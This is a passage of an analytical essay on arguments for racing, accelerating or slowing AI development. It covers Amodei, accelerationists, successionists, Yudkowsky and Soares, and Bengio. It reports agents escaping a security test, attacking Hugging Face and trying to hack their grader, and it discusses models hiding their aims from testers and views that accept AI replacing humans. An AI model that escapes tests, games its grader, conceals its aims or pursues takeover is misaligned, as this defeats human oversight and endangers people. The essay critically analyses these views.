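Many of the people Amodei had in mind did not recognize their views in this. Zvi Mowshowitz's long blog response, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, calls parts of it a clear strawman. It quotes Yudkowsky's reply that theorists imagine a superintelligence with a single goal only because that makes the mechanics easier to explain, and that a machine with a hundred goals would behave just as dangerously. Yudkowsky is right that power is useful for a hundred goals as well as for one. But Amodei also claims that training gives models something like a character, which might restrain how they pursue any goal. Mowshowitz expects such quirks to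 disappear as systems become more capable, and experiments on current models can't settle whether they will.

Mowshowitz also finds the essay short-sighted. He argues that a country of geniuses would immediately start building better AI, so it makes little sense to plan for years of living alongside the original 50 million. He dislikes the term "autonomy risks" because it sounds civilized and avoids the plainer phrase "everyone dies".

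*The Adolescence of Technology* is about the fate of humanity but has little about future generations. Amodei begins and ends with *Contact*, Carl Sagan's story about a first signal from aliens, and imagines thousands of worlds where a species may or may not survive its technological adolescence. He never counts future lives or suggests that most of what matters lies in the far future, and the people he wants to protect are mostly alive now.

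Amodei comes closer to longtermist reasoning in two passages. The first is about "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which in the worst case could crowd out all other life. He grants that this may be unlikely but thinks the consequences are large enough to take seriously, much as Greaves and MacAskill multiply a small probability by a very large loss. In the second, he describes some uses of AI by autocrats as an attempt to permanently take away people's freedom, which is the kind of lasting dystopia Ord counts as an existential catastrophe.

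Some readers have added a grand future to the argument. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* summarized the stakes as whether humanity becomes a "mature, space-faring civilization". Amodei sets no such goal, and in 2024 he complained that talk of space exploration and uploaded minds makes people take the subject less seriously. The "Long-term safety" section of OpenAI's Charter covers research and late-stage competition and does not mention later generations. The race argument, as the companies publish it, therefore relies on the idea of catastrophic or existential risk and does not need longtermism.

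### China as the rival

Altman wrote to Musk about beating Google, but the main rival in Amodei's essays is the Chinese Communist Party. *Machines of Loving Grace* sets out what he calls an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would try to gain a clear lead in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Eventually even its worst adversaries might prefer to accept the offer.

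*The Adolescence of Technology* explains why Dario Amodei fears China in particular. China is second only to the United States in AI, its government is autocratic, and it already runs a high-tech surveillance state. Autocrats today depend on people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, but AI systems might remove that limit. And because each generation of AI can help build the next, whoever gets ahead may be very hard to catch.

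This version of the argument leaves some room for caution. China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity. Amodei argues that if democracies refuse to sell it these chips, they gain a buffer they can use to build AI more carefully and still finish first. He thinks the buffer can last a few years at most, because China will eventually make its own chips. By the same reasoning, democracies should hurry if their lead shrinks, and he acknowledges a tension between taking time over safety and staying ahead of authoritarian states.

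The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to the United States' own security interests. A lead protects democracies only if they can control what they have built. If a superintelligence escapes human control, it makes little difference whether its makers were American or Chinese. A published plan for military superiority also gives China a reason to hurry. Mowshowitz strongly supports the chip controls but doubts that such an adversarial framing will lead to a good outcome. He also thinks the United States is the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others.

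Amodei argues that China would never agree to stop building advanced AI because the technology is so valuable and there is no way to enforce an agreement. But he sees some chance of global restraint on biological weapons, because even dictatorships don't want massive bioterrorist attacks. The same reasoning would apply to an AI slowdown if autocrats came to fear losing control of AI in the same way.

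### Whether a careful company speeds up the race

OpenAI and Anthropic each began when people worried about safety set up another competitor, which is what Tallinn meant by "proliferation".

Anthropic acknowledged the problem in 2023, writing that it must make every effort to keep research motivated by safety from hastening the release of dangerous technology, but that it also could not let its researchers fall far behind the frontier. It generally did not publish work that makes models more capable. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, releasing Claude only once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. The delay was a sacrifice, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime.

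*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier and would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and successors that it described as advancing the frontier, without, according to the post, clearly admitting a change of policy. Private assurances are difficult to check, and *Core views* contains no promise to stay second, only a general aim of not speeding up AI progress.

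In *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, a page of his public notes, Andy Matuschak objects that Anthropic does not discuss incentives. He argues that its founders, funders and employees all stand to gain from going faster, so a claim that they will hold back needs much more support. He also objects that Anthropic does not explain why other companies would pay attention to its safety work.

A careful company that joins the race to build advanced AI might lower the risk of catastrophe by taking the lead, but it might also raise the risk by leaving every company less time for safety work. Both effects are very hard to measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless company leads and 10% if a careful one does, and that joining gives the careful company a 30% chance of leading. The overall risk then falls from 20% to 17%. If the added competition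 raises the risk by more than three percentage points, joining increases the overall risk.

Amodei's claim that others would build AI "nearly as fast" implies that this downside is small. But he also writes that the commercial race will keep heating up, making it increasingly hard to focus on autonomy risks. Anthropic is part of that race and adds to its intensity. Anthropic's best reply is that safety practices also spread between companies, as Constitutional AI and the filters against biological weapons did to some extent. It would have to show that these practices spread faster than competitive pressure does.

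### Whether private firms should build it

Some critics object more to who is building advanced AI than to how fast it is being built. They argue that companies that answer to investors shouldn't make a product that might end humanity. OpenAI's founders once took this concern seriously. "We don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders," Altman said in 2017, explaining why OpenAI was a nonprofit. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes him in a plea to stop OpenAI's restructuring and keep the nonprofit in control.

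OpenAI's official mission has changed since then. Fortune (2026) compared the mission statements in the company's annual filings and found that those for 2016 and 2017 describe an organization "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" that wants to help the world build safe AI. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company cut its statement in 2024 to one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. That sentence does not mention safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar whom Fortune quotes, expects this omission to make it hard to hold the boards of OpenAI and its foundation accountable for safety.

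Amodei concedes that AI companies might use AI to seize power, which he finds "somewhat awkward to say" as the head of one. He lists them fourth, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, and other undemocratic countries with large datacentres. He doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which focuses on protecting shareholders and preventing fraud, is adequate for companies like his. He suggests public scrutiny and binding promises, for example not to build or stockpile military hardware privately. Mowshowitz finds it curious that the companies rank only fourth. Quartz was blunter, describing Amodei as helping to lead the gold rush he warns about.

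The companies argue that powerful AI is coming anyway, and that the public is better off if some of its builders are candid about the danger and ask for regulation. They do not claim that private ownership is ideal, but government control is not obviously safer. Amodei fears states in which a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes that democratic processes, and not only AI labs, should decide the key questions about AI. He does not propose a way to bring this about, and until someone does, the companies will keep making most of those decisions.

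### Whether the argument can justify any pace

If someone else will always build AI nearly as fast, a careful company gains little by slowing down, however fast it is already going. Its rivals can apply the same reasoning to it. The race argument sets no maximum speed, so the companies have had to add limits separately.

OpenAI promised to stop competing under certain conditions. In 2023, Anthropic set out three possibilities: making AI safe might be easy, take a great effort, or be essentially impossible. If it was essentially impossible, Anthropic would gather the evidence, sound the alarm and try to direct the world's institutions towards preventing the development of dangerous AI. It warned that this situation might look promising until very powerful systems existed, so it should act as if safety might be impossible until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. It also planned to commit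 publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards.

By January 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saw a halt as much less realistic, calling the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". If he is right, warning of the danger would probably achieve little. He sees a decent chance that much stronger action will become necessary, but wants stronger evidence of imminent and concrete danger first.

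Harlan Stewart, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, complains that this reverses the burden of proof, because he thinks developers should have to show that their project will not destroy the world. Amodei had already argued that regulation coerces people who doubt the danger and may turn out to be right, and that clumsy rules would cause a backlash against better ones. This caution about regulation is sensible for most products but less reassuring for a technology whose flaws, as Amodei himself writes, may in some cases become evident only when it is too late.

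OpenAI's limits have changed as well. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) compares the Charter with the principles Altman published in April 2026 and finds the new text more political and more concerned with the concentration of power. Altman does not repeat the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project and assist it. Instead, he expects periods in which OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". This would involve more parties than the old promise did, but it is a prediction, and Altman does not specify what would start such a period or who would decide that it had begun.

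Altman defends what he calls iterative deployment, releasing each level of capability so that society can understand it and adapt before the next one. He accepts that adapting takes time, which competitors may not allow.

A slowdown that also binds rivals avoids the problem, because no one falls behind by slowing down. Later in 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued for a coordinated slowdown.

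## The case for building faster

Some people in the industry think that slowing AI would be a disaster. Accelerationism is the view that people should develop AI as fast as possible, and its supporters have different reasons for holding it. Some want cures to arrive sooner because patients will die waiting for them. Others want intelligence to spread beyond the Earth, and a smaller number believe that the future may rightfully belong to AI minds, whether or not any humans are left. Many accelerationists imagine a future as vast as the one Greaves and MacAskill describe, but few are longtermists, and some treat longtermists as opponents.

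### Lives lost to delay

In October 2023 Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Netscape and of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published the essay "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". In a passage that TechRadar reprinted, he wrote that AI could fix many common causes of death, such as car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, and that any slowing of AI would therefore lead to more deaths. Fortune (2023) highlighted his claim that deaths AI could have prevented, had nobody held it back, are "a form of murder".

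The basic argument is sound. If a drug that would save 100,000 people a year arrives two years late, 200,000 people die whom it would have saved, however good the reasons for the delay. The argument doesn't depend on concern for the distant future, since most of the people at risk are alive now.

"Murder" is much harder to defend, because murderers intend to kill, whereas people who want to slow AI down are trying to prevent deaths. The drug example also leaves out anyone the technology might kill. A day later, another Fortune article asked about those lives and whether anybody was seriously proposing to slow down AI in science and medicine.

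That second question weakens Andreessen's argument less than it seems to. Slowing the most capable general models would not affect a program that reads X-rays, but in *Machines of Loving Grace* Amodei expects those models to achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. If he is right, slowing them would also delay the cures.

Andreessen weighs little against the deaths from delay because he does not believe in the danger of an AI catastrophe. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he argued that AI is code that people own and control, and that it has no more reason to kill anyone than a toaster does. But Shulman and Thornley's argument requires only that AI pursue some aim effectively, not that it be alive. Anyone who thinks there is a real chance of catastrophe has to weigh the deaths it would cause against the deaths from delay, and a high enough chance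 reverses Andreessen's conclusion.

Andreessen thinks on the same scale as longtermists, though he is not one. In extracts from the manifesto collected by AI for Less Suffering, he says that the world's population could reach 50 billion and then grow far beyond that as people settle other planets. He also lists ideas that he says have demoralised society for six decades. The list starts with "existential risk" and includes "tech ethics", so he rejects both AI safety and AI ethics. Bostrom and Ord think humanity could permanently lose its great future, whereas Andreessen expects growth to deliver it as long as nobody gets in the way.

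### Altman and abundance

Altman has made a gentler case for speed in essays about abundance. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), he predicted that AI would do more and more work, making most goods cheap, and proposed taxing large companies and land to give every adult American a share of the gains. In *The Intelligence Age* (2024), he looked forward to a repaired climate and a space colony, but warned that if the world builds too few chips and power stations, AI will become a scarce resource that nations fight over and mainly the rich can use.

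Altman's *Abundant Intelligence* (2025) comes closest to Andreessen's position. Altman suggests that with ten gigawatts of computing power, AI might find a cure for cancer or provide a personal tutor for every student on Earth. With too little computing power, people would have to choose between the two. He writes that nobody wants to make that choice, and concludes that more capacity should be built. Like Andreessen, he argues that people die because of delay, but he doesn't call it murder. His conclusion also suits his company, OpenAI, which needs datacentres.

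The weak point is the assumption that a lack of computing power is what delays a cure. Even Amodei's optimistic essay discusses other obstacles at length, such as experiments on living cells, which can't be rushed, and clinical trials.

In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman puts solving the alignment problem first and making superintelligence cheap and widely available second, so he does not claim that speed matters more than safety. The people who benefit in these essays are alive now or will be within a few decades. His reasoning is not longtermist, since he does not count future lives or argue that they should determine what people do today.

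### Effective accelerationism

In May 2022, a Twitter user with the pseudonym Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a name that plays on effective altruism. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, some of his peers welcomed it, some criticised it and several asked what it was. He was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who led work on quantum machine learning at Google X and later founded Extropic, a computer hardware company. The investor Joe Lonsdale's *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement* introduces e/acc as a counterforce to "the degrowth and doomer movements". Andreessen's manifesto lists Beff Jezos among its "patron saints".

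*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, an early statement of the philosophy published in Verdon's newsletter, moves from thermodynamics to economic policy in roughly five steps.

1. When energy flows through matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more energy and disperses it. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
2. Living things are very good at this, so the universe favours life. It favours intelligence still more, because intelligent creatures find new sources of energy faster than evolution can.
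3. Capitalism is also a form of intelligence. Companies and states compete for resources, and the resources go to those that are useful to civilisation.
4. Governments cannot steer this process well. They never have enough information about a chaotic system, and their rules reduce the variety that adaptation depends on.
5. People should therefore speed the process up, and leave markets to find the uses of each new technology.

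Verdon and his allies call this following the "will of the universe". Most free energy lies outside the solar system, so they want intelligence to spread there and capture it. They expect intelligence to become non-biological in the process.

The argument has an obvious gap between what the universe favours and what people should do. One reader commented on the *Notes* with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. England's hypothesis concerns how physical systems behave under a flow of energy. It does not show that using more energy is good. It is also unclear why people would need to promote intelligence if the universe favours it this strongly.

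The fourth step is stronger. Regulators often misjudge new technologies, and competition often leads to uses that no planner would have thought of. But trial and error works because somebody survives each error and learns from it. Extinction leaves no one to learn, which is why Bostrom distinguished terminal disasters from endurable ones. An accelerationist therefore has to show either that AI will not cause such a disaster or that losing humanity would not matter much if machines carried on.

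The *Notes* lean towards the second answer. They compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. They also dismiss the worry that the machines might be "zombies", intelligent but with no inner experience, arguing that evolution would favour conscious minds. But scientists do not agree on what consciousness is for, so nobody can say with confidence that competition will select for it.

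Verdon's movement defines itself against what the *Notes* call the "anti-AGI factions of EA" (effective altruism). It shares longtermism's hope that civilisation will spread across the stars, but longtermists measure success by how well future lives go, while the *Notes* measure it by how much energy civilisation captures and how much intelligence exists. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* treats both movements as a thin philosophical veneer over Silicon Valley's usual impulses. That may explain part of their appeal to founders and investors, but Verdon's arguments give people a reason to fund a dangerous project that Bostrom's would give them a reason to stop.

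### Musk and the light of consciousness

Musk is the best-known builder of AI to have endorsed longtermism, most clearly in his praise for MacAskill's book. In Truthdig's *'Before It's Too Late, Buddy'*, Émile Torres, a former longtermist who is now one of the movement's fiercest critics, reports that Musk also retweeted a link to Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), a paper about how many digital people could live if humanity colonised space. The link came with the line "Likely the most important paper ever written". Torres does not make clear whether Musk wrote that line or passed on someone else's praise, so it is weaker evidence of his views than the remark about the book. In any case, *Astronomical Waste* concludes that safety matters far more than speed.

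Musk usually compares consciousness to a small candle in a dark universe that might go out. He argues that a self-sufficient city on Mars would preserve it if something destroyed civilisation on Earth. A longtermist could accept most of this argument about existential risk, but it supports building rockets quickly more than building AI quickly. Mars would also not be a refuge from superintelligent machines, as Hassabis had warned him.

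Musk has both urged caution about AI and worked to build it. He funded safety research in 2015, and in 2023 he signed a call for a pause and founded an AI company, xAI. On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then passes control to the main system. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace humans, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called the post terrifying.

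Musk did not say that humans should disappear, and people could in principle live alongside the machines they had sent out. But his tone had changed since 2014, when he used the same image as a warning, writing that he hoped humans were not just the bootloader for digital superintelligence.

### Succession

Successionists think that AI is humanity's rightful heir and that people should be willing to hand the world over to it, even if humans then die out. Larry Page and Musk quarreled over this view in 2015. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner who helped found reinforcement learning, has said that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that people should not resist it. Asked about human extinction, he said it would be acceptable if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. David Price called such people "cheerful apocalyptics" in a Wall Street Journal essay,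 which Frank Landymore quotes in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*.

Sutton and Verdon support succession on evolutionary grounds, arguing that more intelligent beings will win and ought to. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, is more worried about people who would accept succession out of compassion. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 9 September 2026), he argues that total utilitarians at AI companies might accept human extinction for the sake of happy AIs. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of wellbeing, meaning pleasure minus suffering, whichever species experiences it.

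Hendrycks argues that if AIs can feel, they might get far more pleasure from each watt than people do, and there could be vastly more of them. Maximising wellbeing would then mean giving them everything. Philosophers have long used an imaginary creature like this, the "utility monster", as an objection to utilitarianism. Hendrycks notes that Carl Shulman and Bostrom renamed it a "super-beneficiary" and discussed a compromise in which such beings receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%.

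That compromise gives reasons both for and against his conclusion. By a simple calculation, a utilitarian who keeps humans alive and comfortable gives up one ten-thousandth of the total, a very small loss for avoiding a conflict. Hendrycks replies that no one can control the outcome so precisely. If voters decided to keep AI permanently under human control, a utilitarian might think this would forfeit most of the wellbeing the universe could hold. That utilitarian might be tempted to release AIs capable of taking over, and to accept some risk that humans would not survive.

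Hendrycks has much less evidence about what company staff believe. He cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and that another 5% or so accept it because they think AI will be fitter to survive. Critch based these estimates on conversations with colleagues, not a survey. Hendrycks then lists personal ties to effective altruism, mostly at Anthropic. Besides the Amodeis' ties to Karnofsky, he mentions that Amanda Askell, who leads work on the character of Anthropic's models, was once married to MacAskill. These ties don't show what any of them thinks about extinction, and Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of them would endorse it. The only employee he cites as openly successionist, Michael Druggan, left xAI after posting such views.

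He nevertheless calls utilitarian influence an "insider threat" and suggests that the US government block it once AI can do most AI research. That would mean screening people for their moral philosophy, and estimates based on conversation and a list of marriages are weak grounds for doing so.

Other reports suggest that successionists exist but are a minority. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (2026), the writer Jasmine Sun recalled a man at a conference workshop who feared that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge after AGI. She did not think most people in the field agreed with him.

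A milder view, that humans should or will give up control to a benevolent AI, seems more common. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes someone at a large AI company who did not want this outcome but saw no alternative, and preferred it to everyone dying. Teslo estimates that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, according to *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026). Amodei rejected the idea in late November 2026, but Williams thinks his earlier writing points towards it. A person can favour rule by AI because they expect it to keep humans alive, so this estimate does not show how many would accept extinction.

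Utilitarians and their sympathisers answered Hendrycks on the Effective Altruism Forum, under a post called *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*. One commenter found it odd to describe a movement almost obsessed with preventing extinction as relaxed about it. A utilitarian may want humans to survive and stay in control, since AIs might feel nothing, suffer, or build a miserable future. The same commenter complained that Hendrycks treats impartiality as false because he dislikes its implications, and noted that slave owners would have disliked them just as much. Hendrycks prefers Eigenism, under which people should give more weight to the wellbeing of those more closely connected to them. Another commenter objected that a table in the Eigenism paper gives the family dog about 75% as much weight as all strangers from other cultures combined.

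The reply most relevant to speed came from a commenter who would like to see a flourishing, sentient superintelligence. The commenter argued that an AI with the wrong aims would pursue whatever its training happened to instil, and would not fill the universe with happiness of any kind. A successionist who cares about wellbeing therefore has to solve the alignment problem first, like everyone else, and has no reason to rush. Verdon's version justifies haste only if one shares his faith that whatever wins the competition will be worth having.

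In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres argues that the word "successionism" leaves out too many people. Many technologists who reject successionism, Torres says, still want "posthumans" to replace our species, as long as these are transformed people, such as those who have merged with machines or copied their minds into computers. Torres calls both groups "pro-extinctionist". But it makes an enormous moral difference whether the people alive today survive the change and whether they have agreed to it. A woman who chooses to copy her mind into a computer has not suffered what happens to someone killed by a machine, even if neither leaves biological descendants.

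## The case for slowing down or stopping

OpenAI and Anthropic treat the fear of a permanent catastrophe as a reason to build AI carefully, while others conclude from the same fear that nobody should build the most powerful systems yet. Their demands have ranged from a six-month pause to a worldwide ban backed by force. Until 2026 these came mostly from outside the leading companies, but in September of that year the heads of those companies also called for slower development.

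### Open letters and statements

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories called on all AI developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Developers would use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts could check. Musk signed the letter, as did more than 1,000 experts, according to Fortune (2023), including Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI.

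The signatories asked whether people should let machines flood the public with propaganda, take over even fulfilling jobs, and eventually outnumber and replace humans. Only the last of these fears is clearly about an existential risk, and none of them depends on counting future lives.

No leading company paused. Amodei, who favoured slowing down by September 2026, still thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of that time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant extent, so he compared studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a fair point about research on the models, but laws and inspection regimes also take time to build, and governments could have started on them in 2023 even though the models were weak. More than three years after the letter, over a thousand employees of AI companies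 wrote that the world still lacked the tools to control the pace of development.

Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety published the Statement on AI Risk on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and had left Google that spring to speak freely about the dangers. The drafters kept the statement to 22 words to avoid disagreement among signatories, according to *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against 'risk of extinction'*, a news report from the time. It probably also attracted signatories because it committed them to nothing. Several chief executives of AI companies signed it and carried on training larger models.

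In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed again. Other signatories included Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

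This ban would have no end date, and it would put the burden of proof on developers, as Harlan Stewart and other critics of Amodei want. But it would cover only superintelligence, so companies could still sell chatbots and drug-discovery tools. A regulator would find it hard to decide which training runs to forbid, because nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until a developer has trained it. The regulator would have to forbid some runs that would have turned out harmless, or risk allowing one that produced superintelligence.

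Later open letters have focused more on enforcement. In October 2026, Hinton and Bengio joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026). The scientists also wanted companies to publicly disclose security breaches involving AI.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky refused to sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. He and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made the full case for stopping in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die.

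Advocates of slowing down or stopping start from how developers make AI. Developers set up a process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, rather than writing the model line by line, and nobody understands what most of those numbers do. Developers therefore cannot directly give a model an aim, or inspect it to find out what aims it has.

Training also doesn't reliably produce the aims it rewards. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it with evolution, which favoured ancestors who passed on their genes. People ended up liking sweet food and sex, then invented artificial sweeteners and contraception, which satisfy those likings without helping to pass on genes. Someone watching early humans could hardly have predicted this. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to want things just as remote from what its trainers rewarded, and they think very few of those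 things would involve keeping people alive. They also think people would be in its way, since people use resources and might build a rival.

They do not claim to know how a conflict would unfold. A beginner playing chess against the best computer program can't predict its moves either, but can predict who will win.

Finally, they argue that there would be no second attempt. Engineers usually learn from failure, but AI developers can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and then have to rely on those methods for a system that is strong enough to do so. If the methods fail then, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs.

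Few researchers dispute Yudkowsky and Soares's description of how developers make models, but their comparison with evolution is more open to question. Evolution could not inspect a brain or correct a bad habit, whereas developers can test a model millions of times, study parts of its workings and retrain it. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a sufficiently capable model could hide its aims from its testers. How much this matters depends on how suddenly dangerous capabilities arrive. If each model is only slightly stronger than the last, developers may notice the aims going wrong while they can still intervene.

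The title also expresses more certainty than a chain of arguments can easily support. Take four claims: that developers can't read a model's aims, that the aims will be wrong, that the machine would win, and that there is no second attempt. If each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it (an invented number), the chance that all four are true is about 41%. That is far from certain, but few people would accept that risk of dying.

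The race argument fails if superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who builds it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international treaty that stops everyone from building it. They suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of 2024's best AI chips without international monitoring, or to publish research that makes AI more efficient. States would have to be willing to destroy a datacentre operating in violation of the treaty, even at some risk of war. Only a very high estimate of the danger could justify such enormous demands.

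The "everyone" in the title means people alive now. Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine in 2023 about the grief of watching a daughter lose her first tooth and thinking that she won't get to grow up. He has hoped since the 1990s for a vast human future in space, which extinction would also prevent, but his case for a ban doesn't depend on that hope.

### Bengio's appeal to company staff

On 8 October 2026 the newsletter Transformer published an open letter in which Bengio (2026) asked researchers who put safety first to leave frontier AI companies. He admits he spent years minimising his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He changed his mind when he saw from ChatGPT how far the technology had come. He found it unbearable to leave the future of his children and grandchildren to chance.

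Bengio had used a slightly longer time horizon in September. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he speaks of choices that will shape "generations to come". People often talk about nuclear weapons or the climate this way, and it is very different from multiplying probabilities by 10¹⁴ future lives.

Bengio rejects the race argument, whether it is about China or about American companies that each trust only themselves to use AI morally. He thinks neither the United States nor China, nor any of the companies, is prepared to build AI safely. He also thinks safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

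His appeal could backfire, because the companies can replace the staff who worry most with people who worry less. Bengio grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. Leaving reduces the danger only if it slows the companies more than it weakens their safety work, or if the people who leave do something more useful elsewhere. Bengio has LawZero in mind for some of them. The non-profit, which he founded in 2025, is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and the governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it.

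Bengio wants people to develop AI differently, not give it up. This is hard to reconcile with his statement that no risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Nobody can prove that a powerful system carries no risk, so taken literally, the statement would rule out LawZero's systems too.

### The companies call for a slowdown

In January 2026 Amodei called the idea of substantially slowing AI untenable. By June, OpenAI wanted an international organisation that could slow frontier development "when needed", and Anthropic had made a similar statement a week earlier, as Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

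In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Altman said it was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally", according to Semafor. That month 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Anthropic's co-founders, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control it, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the statement. Zuckerberg, whose company Meta also builds large models, disagreed and said he was surprised that the discussion was "so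 filled with doom".

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years of doing research there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and concentrating on beating each other, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives express more fear in private than in the press. The post had more than 115 million views by the next day. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he gave up money to speak out, because he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested.

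Coxon asked researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. Fortune (2026) complained that he did not propose a policy. He told Time that many of his colleagues had accepted the race as a fact and only tried to make their own work as safe as possible. This attitude can be self-fulfilling. One researcher who stops working changes very little, but if most researchers refused to continue on the present terms, the companies could not carry on as before.

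Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

This figure is much more alarming than Ord's 10%, which covered every kind of existential catastrophe from AI over a whole century. It is Hubinger's personal judgement, and other experts would give very different numbers. But with about eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths, not counting future lives. Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but disagreed about where a worried researcher should work, and he stayed at Anthropic.

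### *We Must Pace the Frontier*

On Saturday 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up.

Two developments had convinced him. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). He was also shaken by the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents had pursued targets nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the world's internet-connected machinery and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that worse would follow as AI improved.

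Amodei thinks developers could now use extra time well, because current models are capable enough to show how alignment succeeds and fails. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them even one or two more years before models became critically capable. He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

1. Each frontier company lets a team of outside evaluators work inside it with the kind of access employees have. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei takes the idea partly from banking, where supervisors sometimes sit among a bank's staff.
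2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support for this, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China's, and take seriously how hard it is to verify that everyone complies.

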